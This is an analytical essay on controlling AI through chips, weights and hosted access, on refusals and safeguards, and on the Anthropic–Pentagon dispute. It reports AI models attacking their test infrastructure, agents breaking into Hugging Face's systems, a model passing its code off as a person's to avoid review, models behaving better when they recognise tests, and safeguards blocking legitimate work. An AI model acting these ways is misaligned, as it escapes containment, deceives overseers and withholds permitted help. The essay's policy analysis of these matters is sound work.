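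Nuclear security provides good evidence for this view. Inspectors who look for diversion by governments and guards who prevent theft deal with the same scarce, hard-to-copy plutonium. Acton even considers security the simpler problem, because it aims to deny thieves the material altogether, while nonproliferation has to allow some uses and prevent others. Yet only nonproliferation has a comprehensive binding treaty. The superpowers' reluctance to accept foreign supervision of their own plants helps explain that difference, while the physical properties of plutonium can't.

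Daley gives a similar example from the test-ban talks of 1963. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had proposed three on-site inspections a year, and the Americans wanted seven. Scientists could estimate how often an earthquake might resemble an underground explosion, but both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Politicians therefore help to set both *m*₁ and *m*₂ in the formula above.

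Industry's influence is sometimes hard to separate from the technology's properties. To protect their trade secrets, chemical companies lobbied for limits on inspections under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. They had so much to protect because so much of the civilian economy depends on chemistry. Likewise, American software companies gained political allies against the rules on exporting encryption once millions of people needed it and foreign programmers could supply it.

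Governments have also overridden commercial hopes for political reasons. In 1976 President Ford suspended commercial reprocessing in the United States, and his successor, Jimmy Carter, extended the suspension indefinitely to discourage other countries from separating plutonium. The government could do this because reprocessing needs large, licensed plants. An order to stop writing encryption software, which needs no such plants, would have been far harder to enforce.

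The political explanation better explains why governments chose a particular line, while the two conditions better explain whether they could hold it. The histories of cars and ciphers can't fully separate these explanations, because Cincinnati's speed governor was crude and had powerful opponents, and by the late 1990s the 40-bit export limit was easy to avoid and unpopular with business. The talks over missiles and satellites are more informative, because the same two governments could verify limits on one technology but not the other.

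## Chips, model weights and hosted access as control points for AI

Like ciphers, AI models can serve many purposes, but they need far more equipment. A developer trains a large model on thousands of specialised chips and stores the result as a file of weights. Most developers of leading models keep the file to themselves and let customers use the model over the internet, which is called hosted access. A government can try to control AI through the chips, the weights or the hosted service.

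| Control point | What someone can see | What they can stop | How they lose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | How many chips a buyer receives and, if the data centre keeps honest records, who rents them | Sales, and rentals above a certain size | Smuggling, front companies, chips from other suppliers |
| Weights | Whether the developer has published them | A planned release or transfer | A single leak or publication |
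| Hosted access | Every account and request | One request, one customer or the whole service | False identities, users who get around the safeguards, similar models that anyone can download |

### Why renting chips escaped the export rules

The best AI chips come mainly from one American designer, Nvidia, and very few factories can make them. This gives the United States a control point that it never had with ciphers. The US government bans sales of the most advanced chips to China. In October 2023 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs most American export controls, also restricted shipments to other countries if the chips were for an entity headquartered in China.

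Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in someone else's data centre, in Malaysia for example, so that only data travelled to China. Export law had developed around goods, software and technical knowledge, and a customer who rents computing power receives none of these. The Bureau took this position in a 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

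Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand ranked among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that remote access supplied about 24 percent of China's AI computing power and smuggling another 22 percent, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. If those estimates are right, nearly half of China's AI computing power came from chips that Chinese companies could not lawfully buy.

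In January 2025, the Biden administration tried a much broader approach, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for close allies. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It instead warned companies that training models for Chinese firms could be a sign of a prohibited military or weapons use, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes, and left them to judge the risk themselves.

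### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 and replaced it with a narrower interim final rule, which took effect before the public had commented on it. The Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives its aim as keeping foreign companies from using rented American chips to train advanced models.

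A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will give covered companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Covered companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. For one chip, the measure is:

TPP = 2 × R × b

R is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second, in trillions, and b is the number of bits in each number it multiplies. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 989.5 trillion of these steps per second with 8-bit numbers, so each H100 counts as 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832 units. The limit is therefore about 750 H100s, or 758 by the calculation in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Only 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips would exceed it.

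A cluster of 758 H100s is small for training. The AI Diffusion Rule had treated a model as advanced if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations. At 40 percent of their top speed with 16-bit numbers, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and would need more than ten years to reach that total. Finishing in 100 days would take about 29,000 H100s, nearly forty times the limit. The limit therefore also applies to data centres far too small to train a leading model from scratch. They could still run a finished model for many customers, and the Bureau says it wants to limit running advanced models as well as training them.

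Several provisions make the limit harder to get around. Data centres that share their work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting the chips between buildings. An operator needs a licence if it starts renting to covered companies after it has received the chips. Operators already doing this when the rule came out have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. Exporters must find out how a data centre checks its customers and who owns them. If the data centre won't provide this information, the Bureau will presume the exporter knows about a violation unless the exporter can resolve the doubt.

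A separate provision requires a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau considers diversion likely. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports.

The new limit does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips that stay in the country are not exported. A Chinese company could apparently rent the same number of chips in Virginia without triggering the limit. American officials can inspect a data centre in Virginia more easily than one in Malaysia, but the customer would get the same computing power.

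### Legal authority and enforcement

Lawyers doubt that the Bureau has the power to do all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law. Its sponsor, Michael Lawler, told Congress that existing controls did not apply to remote access, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

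The Bureau's best defence is probably that it is regulating chips, not a service. American export law already restricts what foreign buyers may do with some goods after they receive them, and a rule about who benefits from a chip could be another such restriction. This defence is stronger for a supplier that ships new chips than for a foreign data centre that ships nothing and has owned its chips for years.

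The Bureau's view of past rentals is more questionable. It now holds that its 2023 rule always required a licence for chips shipped to a data centre where a covered company would use more than half the computing power. It has told companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims "contestable". That seems too weak, since the Bureau's published advice had suggested the opposite for more than a decade.

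The government was divided over the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to enforce it, but the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

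Enforcement also depends on having enough inspectors. In 2025 the United States had eight export-control officers at its embassies worldwide, including one for all of Southeast Asia. The government expects to have 20 by the end of 2026, and perhaps 65 a year later if Congress provides the money. They visit sites to check that the chips are still there, much as a nuclear inspector counts fuel assemblies. According to an American indictment, an officer who visited a Southeast Asian warehouse in December 2025 inspected dummy servers carrying stickers peeled from the real ones. In the case, which is still going on, prosecutors accuse the company of shipping servers to China that it had bought for at least $510 million, Mint reports.

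Industry officials told Mint that the new rule could increase smuggling, because some small operators with only Chinese customers may earn more by selling their chips secretly than by looking for new customers. That would be worse for American officials than the rentals were, because an officer can find a rented chip in Malaysia and its owner can cut off the customer, and neither is possible once the chip has been smuggled.

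The rule still seems to have had some effect. The day after it came into force, the Malaysian branch of Damac, a Dubai company that provides infrastructure for Alibaba's computing, gave up a deposit and cancelled a $49 million land purchase. Some operators had already written contracts that let them drop Chinese customers if American rules changed. China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion". Malaysia and its neighbours never agreed to it, and the operators' cooperation depends largely on their need for American chips.

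### Weights as copyable files

Unlike chips, model weights are data and can be copied. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte. That fits on a cheap portable drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second can send it abroad in a little over two hours. Once a developer publishes the file, officials can punish the developer, but they can't retrieve the copies or see who has them. They were in much the same position when anyone could buy a book containing the code of Pretty Good Privacy.

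The comparison with cipher code fails because an AI company gains much less from publishing its best model than cryptographers gain from publishing a cipher. Publishing a cipher lets others look for its flaws. If a company published its best model, competitors could offer it for free, even though it cost the company a great deal to train. Many companies therefore guard their weights for commercial reasons, whatever the law requires.

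The other difference is that anyone can run a cipher on an ordinary phone, while a very large model needs expensive hardware. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 of them, and in practice probably two servers with eight each. Weights are therefore more like stolen centrifuge designs, which are useless without an enrichment plant, although the hardware needed to run a model is much smaller than such a plant. A data centre just below the new limit could run about 47 copies of the model at once, and smaller models need much less hardware.

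The United States briefly planned to control weights directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, added some closed models (those with unpublished weights) to the export list. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that the control applied to closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination, and officials would normally have refused one except for 18 allies and partners. The control also covered some foreign models trained on chips subject to American rules, but not models with published weights.

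The November 2026 rule removed this control on model weights along with the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule. The government had never enforced the control, so little changed in practice. But a developer that wants to install its best model in a foreign data centre no longer faces the prospect of needing a licence for the weights. The control applied to unreleased weights, when officials could still have influenced where the developer kept them. The November rule's limits on chips can slow down someone who obtains the weights, but they do not prevent copying.

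How much a control on closed weights could achieve depends on how soon an open model, whose weights anyone can download, can do the same things. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, it put the average lag at about three months, but it used a different measure, so the two figures don't necessarily show that the gap shrank by three-quarters. More recently, researchers in the United States and China have put the lead of American models over Chinese ones at roughly six months, according to Mint. That comparison is relevant here because many of the strongest open models are Chinese.

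On these estimates, keeping a model's weights secret delays wide access to similar abilities by a few months to a year. That could be valuable if it gives software companies time to fix flaws that the model can find, but it is a short time for writing a treaty or training a new inspectorate. The delay is also an average over many tasks, and an open model may catch up sooner on the task that worries officials.

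### The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

With hosted access, the provider keeps the weights and can see what customers ask. It can refuse one request, close one account or change the model's behaviour for everyone overnight, as Waymo did with its cars. It can also give some customers a version of the model with looser safeguards. No nuclear supplier or carmaker has had such detailed control over a product after delivery.

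In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, over a weakness in their safeguards. Their maker, the American company Anthropic, shut off access for everyone, including Americans. The government lifted the order on 30 June.

Hosted services have difficulty restricting access by nationality. A provider can estimate a customer's location from their internet address, but a location check would misclassify both a French engineer in Chicago and an American in Paris. A business customer may have thousands of employees sharing one connection, and the provider may not know their names or nationalities. A company that has to comply quickly and can't check everyone's citizenship has little choice but to turn the service off.

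The order also went well beyond the traditional reach of export law. According to Legal 500, the Bureau had long held that a company does not export software by letting foreigners use it on an American server, provided they can't download it. That position makes more sense for accounting software than for an AI model, because using a hosted model can give a foreigner much of the benefit of having its weights.

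A weakness in a safeguard is a technical fault, and the usual response is to repair it or withdraw the product until it is fixed. The order instead restricted who could use the product. That was poorly suited to the fault, because an American who knew how to get around the safeguard could have done so as easily as a foreigner. Officials could reasonably have worried more about foreign intelligence services than about American criminals, but those services can hire Americans or use stolen accounts. Anthropic's complete shutdown, though disruptive, was closer to how a carmaker would treat a dangerous defect.

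A government can act this quickly only while the weights stay with the provider. If Anthropic had published the weights of the two models, neither the company nor the government could have suspended them. Hosted access therefore offers the most precise control of the three control points, but the company holds that control, so officials have to give it orders and rely on its records, as they do with the operator of a driverless car fleet. Customers can also switch to an open model or a provider in another country if restrictions last long enough.

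### What chips reveal about purpose

Monitoring computing more closely may not solve this problem. Mark Daley, who gave the fermenter example, argues that better monitoring also reveals more trade secrets. An inspector who counts chips learns little about what they are doing and little that the owner wants to hide. Reading the programs and data could teach the inspector much more about their purpose, but it would also show how a company trains its models and what its customers have entrusted to it. In terms of the earlier formula, better instruments help inspectors reach *m*₁, the amount they need to see, but do not raise *m*₂, the amount the owner will tolerate.

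One possible solution is a device that examines the secret information but reports only a simple result, such as whether a training run has passed an agreed size. Nuclear specialists have studied similar devices for checking warheads, which would show inspectors a pass or a fail but not the measurements. Both sides would have to trust the device, and it could check only what they had agreed on in advance. It could check whether a run exceeded 10²⁶ operations, but not whether a model was meant for biological weapons, because that depends on what people do with the model later.

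Chip counts do set an upper limit on how much computing anyone could have done, which is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and the time they ran. At the same 40 percent efficiency, 758 H100s running for 90 days could do about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a fortieth of the amount that defined an advanced model under the AI Diffusion Rule. An inspector who trusts the count can therefore rule out a very large training run. A nuclear inspector can similarly conclude that a site has too little plutonium for a bomb, although computing, unlike plutonium production, leaves no material to weigh afterwards.

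Below that ceiling, the count gives almost no information about purpose. Power use and network traffic may help distinguish training, which keeps many linked chips busy for weeks, from answering customers' requests, which rises and falls during the day. But they can't show whether a model trained on protein data will help design a medicine or a toxin, because the chips do the same multiplications for both.

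The Bureau's reasons for the November rule include the use of AI for weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation, but the rule's main test is where the customer has its headquarters. American officials also relied on the customer's identity when they relaxed the encryption rules in 2000. Identity is a crude guide to purpose, since a Chinese hospital may need a licence to rent chips for analysing scans, while a criminal in a country without an embargo does not.

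Even the end user's identity can be hard to establish. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also covers a data centre with a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. An exporter selling to a data centre may therefore have to find out whom the data centre's customers serve, and each company in that chain has business reasons not to tell.

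The rule has one exemption that depends on purpose. A data centre may rent chips to covered companies without a licence if the companies use them only for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or posts that people see online, and the exporter reports this to the Bureau. The systems may only rank, filter or suggest, and must not generate new content. Alibaba and ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, run huge recommender systems and also build advanced AI models. Both kinds of work can run on the same chips, and engineers now use some of the same techniques for both. Unless someone monitors what the chips are running, officials have to take a company's word that it never switches between them. Daley expects owners to resist that kind of access.

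## Whether a general-purpose model can be made safe apart from its uses

An inspector who counts chips can't tell what a model is for, but the model receives the request itself. Suppose someone gives an AI model the code of a hospital's appointment system and asks it to find a security flaw and prove that the flaw is real. The person may work for the hospital and want to repair the flaw, or may belong to a gang that plans to lock the hospital's records and demand a ransom. Both need the same answer, at least until the defender starts writing a repair.

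The model has the request, the code, the earlier conversation and the results of any tools it uses. It can't check whether the person works for the hospital, whether the hospital agreed to the test, or what will happen to the answer, so an attacker can claim to be a defender. The provider knows a little more, such as who pays for the account and what else they have asked.

When Anthropic launched two new models in June 2026, it acknowledged that queries that help security professionals and biologists could be dangerous coming from someone else. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) traces the problem to generality, which makes a civilian model easy to convert to military use. A model that helps doctors with diagnoses could also help an army triage casualties. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, the two uses have low distinguishability, meaning they are hard to tell apart.

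Suppose 10,000 people ask a model for the hospital flaw and 100 of them are attackers. If all the messages look alike, a model that turns away 90 percent of the attackers also turns away 90 percent of the 9,900 defenders. Better training can't fix this, because the messages don't contain the information needed to tell the two groups apart. A check on identities and employers can help. If it admits 95 percent of the defenders and 5 percent of the attackers, 9,405 defenders and 5 attackers get through. These numbers are invented, and real attackers' messages often contain clues, but part of the decision will always depend on facts outside the conversation.

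### What engineers can study without choosing uses

Some failures would matter to both the hospital and the gang. The model might report a flaw that doesn't exist, ignore an instruction to leave the live system alone, or act outside the environment its operator meant to confine it to. Researchers can therefore study reliability, obedience to authorised instructions and containment without deciding who may look for flaws, much as cryptographers can test a cipher without knowing who will use it.

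OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test of this kind. OpenAI gave its models very hard tasks in a simulated environment, where they had to write exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a security flaw. The models could also attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. Because OpenAI had told the models to write exploits, the test measured only whether they kept to the task, and it did not require deciding which customers should get such help.

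A result of zero in one simulated setting doesn't show what Astra would do in others, and OpenAI ran the test itself. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June models reports significant rates of such awareness, which did not always appear in the models' written reasoning. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) says that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than before under some adversarial conditions. These are serious gaps in the evidence, but researchers can work on them without deciding which uses to permit.

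Anthropic's June release also supports separating a model's technical safety from the governance of its uses. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic reported the alignment result for Mythos 5 and expected Fable 5's to be similar, so it used one assessment for a model released under two policies on use.

### Refusals as use policy

However, that assessment counted cooperation with a user's misuse as misaligned behaviour, alongside deception, so someone had to define misuse before anyone could score it.

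Training raises the same difficulty. A developer rewards a model for refusing certain requests, and the rule about use then becomes part of the weights. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives unusually clear evidence of this. Daybreak is the company's programme for approved security workers. Its Blue tier removes the separate filters around a model, and its Red tier offers models trained specially for security work. OpenAI measured how often each version completed advanced security requests, such as writing a chain of exploits:

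| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with filters | Ordinary customers | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without filters | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference, while retraining Sol to produce GPT-5.6-Cyber made a very large one, so the policy for these requests was in the weights. Greater skill can't explain much of the gap, because Sol did better than the retrained model on one of OpenAI's standard tests of exploit writing. OpenAI designed the measure to show the effect of reduced refusals, so the 2 percent figure is weak evidence about everyday security work, where the filters may matter more. The result also means that anyone who obtains a model's weights and can afford to retrain it may be able to change its policy.

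The techniques for making refusals hard to evade probably don't depend much on what the model refuses, so defenders of separation can compare a refusal to a speed limiter, which engineers install and somebody else sets. The comparison is only partly right, because a speed limit is a single number, whereas Anthropic trained its security filters on examples of forbidden exchanges and generated variations of them. If a legislature banned "help with hacking", the people choosing the examples would still have to decide whether the ban covers the hospital request.

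### Agents and rules of conduct

A model that only answers questions leaves people to act on the answers. An agent, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, has to choose the steps. Suppose a shop asks an agent to fix its payment page by morning, and the agent finds an employee's password that would let it finish. If the shop said nothing about passwords, a default from training determines whether the agent uses the password, leaves it alone or asks first. The shop can't settle every such case in advance, because it uses an agent to avoid that work.

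Anthropic found that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. In one example, it tried to pass its code off as a person's to avoid a second review. Such actions don't require a malicious user, so developers of agents have to build in rules about honesty and other people's property, just as Waymo had to build in the rule about school buses. Boeglin's proposal to align AI to existing law would supply many of these rules.

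This argument weakens the separation less than it first appears to. A rule against using other people's passwords applies equally in a shop, a hospital and a bank, just as a red light applies equally to a courier and a tourist. Engineers have to build in rules of conduct, but they can still leave many questions about purpose to others. Conduct and purpose are hardest to separate when an action is acceptable only with permission. Probing a hospital's computer system is ordinary work if the hospital has agreed to it and usually a crime if it hasn't, and the model often can't find out whether the hospital has agreed.

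### One model with two sets of safeguards

Developers now enforce part of their use policy outside the model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and limited Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that protect important software. A detector screens Fable 5's internal activity and sends anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. If the conversation is blocked, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most of Anthropic's services.

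The filters cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities by training another model on its answers, and work on building leading AI models. Anthropic gives safety reasons for the last two, though those filters also protect it from competitors.

In a demanding test of exploit writing, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Falling back to Opus 4.8 removes much of this ability. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit for Firefox flaws in 88.4 percent of trials, compared with 8.8 percent for Opus 4.8. Anthropic deliberately blocks work that could serve either attack or defense, so the hospital's engineer loses as much help as the gang does.

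People who try to evade the filters are a harder test. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal way around them and found none, but Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Later that month a weakness in the safeguards led to the government's access order. When Anthropic restored the service, it added a new filter that flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

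At launch, the filters intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but they affected some users much more than others because Fable 5 initially passed most biology and chemistry requests to the older model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut the biology interventions by about 85 percent, which helped people with everyday questions such as how to read a lab result. The drop suggests that many of the earlier interventions were unnecessary, but Anthropic could also have achieved it by accepting more risk.

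The safeguards affect ordinary work too. In one test of computer use, both Fable 5 and its successor scored zero on any task where the safeguards intervened, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Business customers also lost some privacy, because Anthropic began keeping their traffic for 30 days to look for misuse. The company still used the two-version design in November 2026, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*, and was planning a way to monitor prompts while they stay in the customer's own storage.

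### Verified access

OpenAI restricts Astra in a similar way. The ordinary version reviews code for flaws and fixes them but refuses to write exploits that prove a flaw is real, according to Campus Technology. So it would help the hospital's engineer with only part of the request. OpenAI first gave the full functions to a small group of testers that included the US government, and planned to extend access through Daybreak.

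To join Daybreak, people must verify their identity and make legal declarations about their work. OpenAI monitors what they do, and since September 2026 individual members have had to log in with a hardware security key. These checks give OpenAI some of the information that a message lacks, but a verified security worker can still misuse the model or lose control of an account.

For everyone else, OpenAI relies on the model's refusals, backed by filters. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into forbidden security work, Astra itself refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI warned that its safety checks could also interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security, but it did not say how often. Many defenders were already facing high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber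 defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

These arrangements separate technical safety from use governance within a product but not between institutions. The same company trains the model, lists the forbidden uses and decides who counts as a defender. By contrast, drivers get their licences from a state that doesn't sell cars. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees defensive security as a critical source of revenue, which gives it a reason to approve customers as well as to check them. OpenAI declined to name the organisations with full access to Astra, so outsiders can't judge how well it chose them. Customers can also object to a company's list of forbidden uses, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic's.

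### Rules for models, uses or developers

Governments could take over some of these decisions, but they would first have to choose whom to regulate. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) argues for regulating uses. He writes that the law punishes murder whatever the weapon, and that there are no separate rules for making hammers. Fraud and civil-rights violations are already illegal when committed with AI, so prosecutors may need training more than new laws. He also argues that rules on development would hurt startups most, because large companies can afford the lawyers. Perault wrote this for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that invests in startups, but his point about compliance costs is reasonable.

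His approach works well against the ransom gang if the police can find it. It works less well if the gang is abroad and the hospital has already lost its records, because punishment deters only people who expect to be caught. The comparison with hammers also fails for agents, because they can choose what to act on.

Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a related objection. If training has made a model deceptive, its users will usually be unable to detect the deception and may be its victims. Rules on uses can also apply very broadly. A bill before the Texas legislature in early 2025 would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs or services. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought it might have covered a small business that advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

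They are just as critical of rules that apply to particular models. A California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from that year, outperformed many leading models at coding but was almost certainly below that threshold. Models like it improve partly by doing more computing when they answer, which a training threshold doesn't count. A law could instead apply to models with dangerous properties, but developers would then have a reason not to look for those properties.

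Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating developers whose spending passes a threshold, for example $1 billion a year. They compare AI companies to banks, whose products can become risky overnight if the bank's own processes fail. A drug, by contrast, seldom becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after shipping it. Fable 5 fits the bank comparison because Anthropic made one filter stricter and another looser within two months of launch, and either change could affect how much harm the same model could do.

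Rules that apply only above a spending limit would miss a small group using a cheap or stolen model. Regulating developers also doesn't determine which uses are acceptable. If the law only requires a company to manage its risks, the company still decides which uses to forbid.

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) compares seven possible targets for regulation, from chip makers to end users, without recommending one. One factor it considers is who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. For the hospital request, the answer depends on the kind of prevention. The user knows whether the hospital agreed, the developer can look for suspicious patterns across many accounts, and the hospital can repair its software. A law aimed at only one of them would waste what the others know or can do.

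The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on several of these parties. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, including their acceptable-use policies. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train belongs in this group. The Act also bans a few uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and classes others, such as ranking job applicants, as high-risk. Once the high-risk rules apply, both the supplier of a ranking system and the employer using it will have duties. A company that turns a general chatbot into such a system will take on the supplier's duties.

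In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht calls this combination confusing and burdensome, because one system can face general-purpose, risk-specific and sector-specific requirements at once. He would rather regulate what goes into AI, including the companies that build it and the computing power they use, and accept that some scams and other crimes will become easier. Two sets of duties do overlap and cost more than one, but they place each duty on someone with the relevant information. An employer can see how a system treats its applicants but knows little about how the model was trained, while the developer knows how it was trained but little about how it treats those applicants.

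### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test required exploits, but not an attack on an outside company. Checking the user's identity would not have helped, because OpenAI was the user and had a legitimate reason to measure what its models could do.

Nobody intended the break-in, so it was a failure of technical safety. OpenAI responded to it as one, pausing some of its training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation, network controls, monitoring and alignment training. OpenAI now treats malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as separate routes to harm. But the agents failed by doing something the law forbids people to do, so engineers can't define this failure without a rule about conduct.

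OpenAI says later tests showed that the safeguards it was using for customers at the time would have prevented the break-in. Filters built largely to stop malicious customers could therefore also have contained the company's own agents. Testers have a reason to switch such filters off, because they can't otherwise measure a model's full abilities, but they then depend entirely on the model's own restraint and the barriers around it.

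The incident is also a good argument for regulating developers. Rules for customers would not have applied, and Leicht points out that product regulation doesn't cover models that a company runs internally. A year earlier, Ball and Ramakrishnan had identified internal deployment as a gap in rules for models. Criminal law is a poor substitute, because hacking offences usually require intent.

Barak's standard of obedience to the operator doesn't fully cover the case either. OpenAI could authorise an attack on its own test machines but not on Hugging Face's. If OpenAI's instructions didn't mention other companies, an obedient agent would still need a default rule about their property. Few people would dispute that rule, and engineers can build it in without deciding which customers may get help with exploits.

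Leicht expects responsibility to become harder to assign as agents act on vaguer instructions or work for many people at once. Responsibility was easy to assign in this case because one company had trained the agents, set their task and run the computers. If several companies had shared the agents, each could have blamed the others' instructions or the developer's training.

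## The Anthropic and Pentagon dispute over permitted uses

OpenAI both built and used the agents that broke into Hugging Face. When a developer sells a model to someone else, the two may disagree about who decides how it may be used. Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, disagreed about this in 2025 and 2026. Anthropic wanted its terms to rule out two uses, and the Pentagon wanted to be free to use the model for anything the law allowed.

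### From the contract to the designations

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used a special version called Claude Gov, and in July it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a person's approval.

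That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Meanwhile, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was exchanging drafts with Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the two sides couldn't agree.

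Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or possibly use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company, even those unrelated to defence.

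On 3 March Hegseth signed formal designations under two laws. Section 3252 protects the Pentagon's national security systems, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) lets federal agencies more generally exclude risky suppliers. Anthropic challenged the first designation in San Francisco and the second in Washington. Negotiations had not quite ended when Michael emailed Amodei on 4 March that "we are very close here".

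### The case for "any lawful use"

The Pentagon's position rests partly on the argument that Congress, the courts and an elected president decide what the American military may do, and Anthropic is unelected. If every supplier added its own prohibitions, officers would have to check several companies' terms before an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

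The Pentagon also worried that a constrained model could fail during an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a prohibition. Anthropic was offering flexibility, but calling a supplier would be of little use to a commander under missile attack.

Contract restrictions and model refusals need different remedies. The Pentagon needed new terms to be legally free to use Claude as it wished, although a contract clause can't make software stop working. Deleting the clause wouldn't remove any refusal that Anthropic had trained into the model, so only testing could show whether Claude would do the work.

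### Unreliable weapons and mass surveillance

Anthropic had a different main reason for each prohibition. It said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the consequences of a mistake. It opposed domestic mass surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*.

The objection to weapons is a technical-safety claim about a particular use, so a sufficiently reliable model would remove it. A model that misidentifies one vehicle in a thousand could still save an intelligence analyst a great deal of work, because the analyst can check its answers before anyone acts on them. If a weapon fires on the model's answers alone, the same error rate means about 50 mistakes in 50,000 vehicles, and some of those mistakes could kill civilians.

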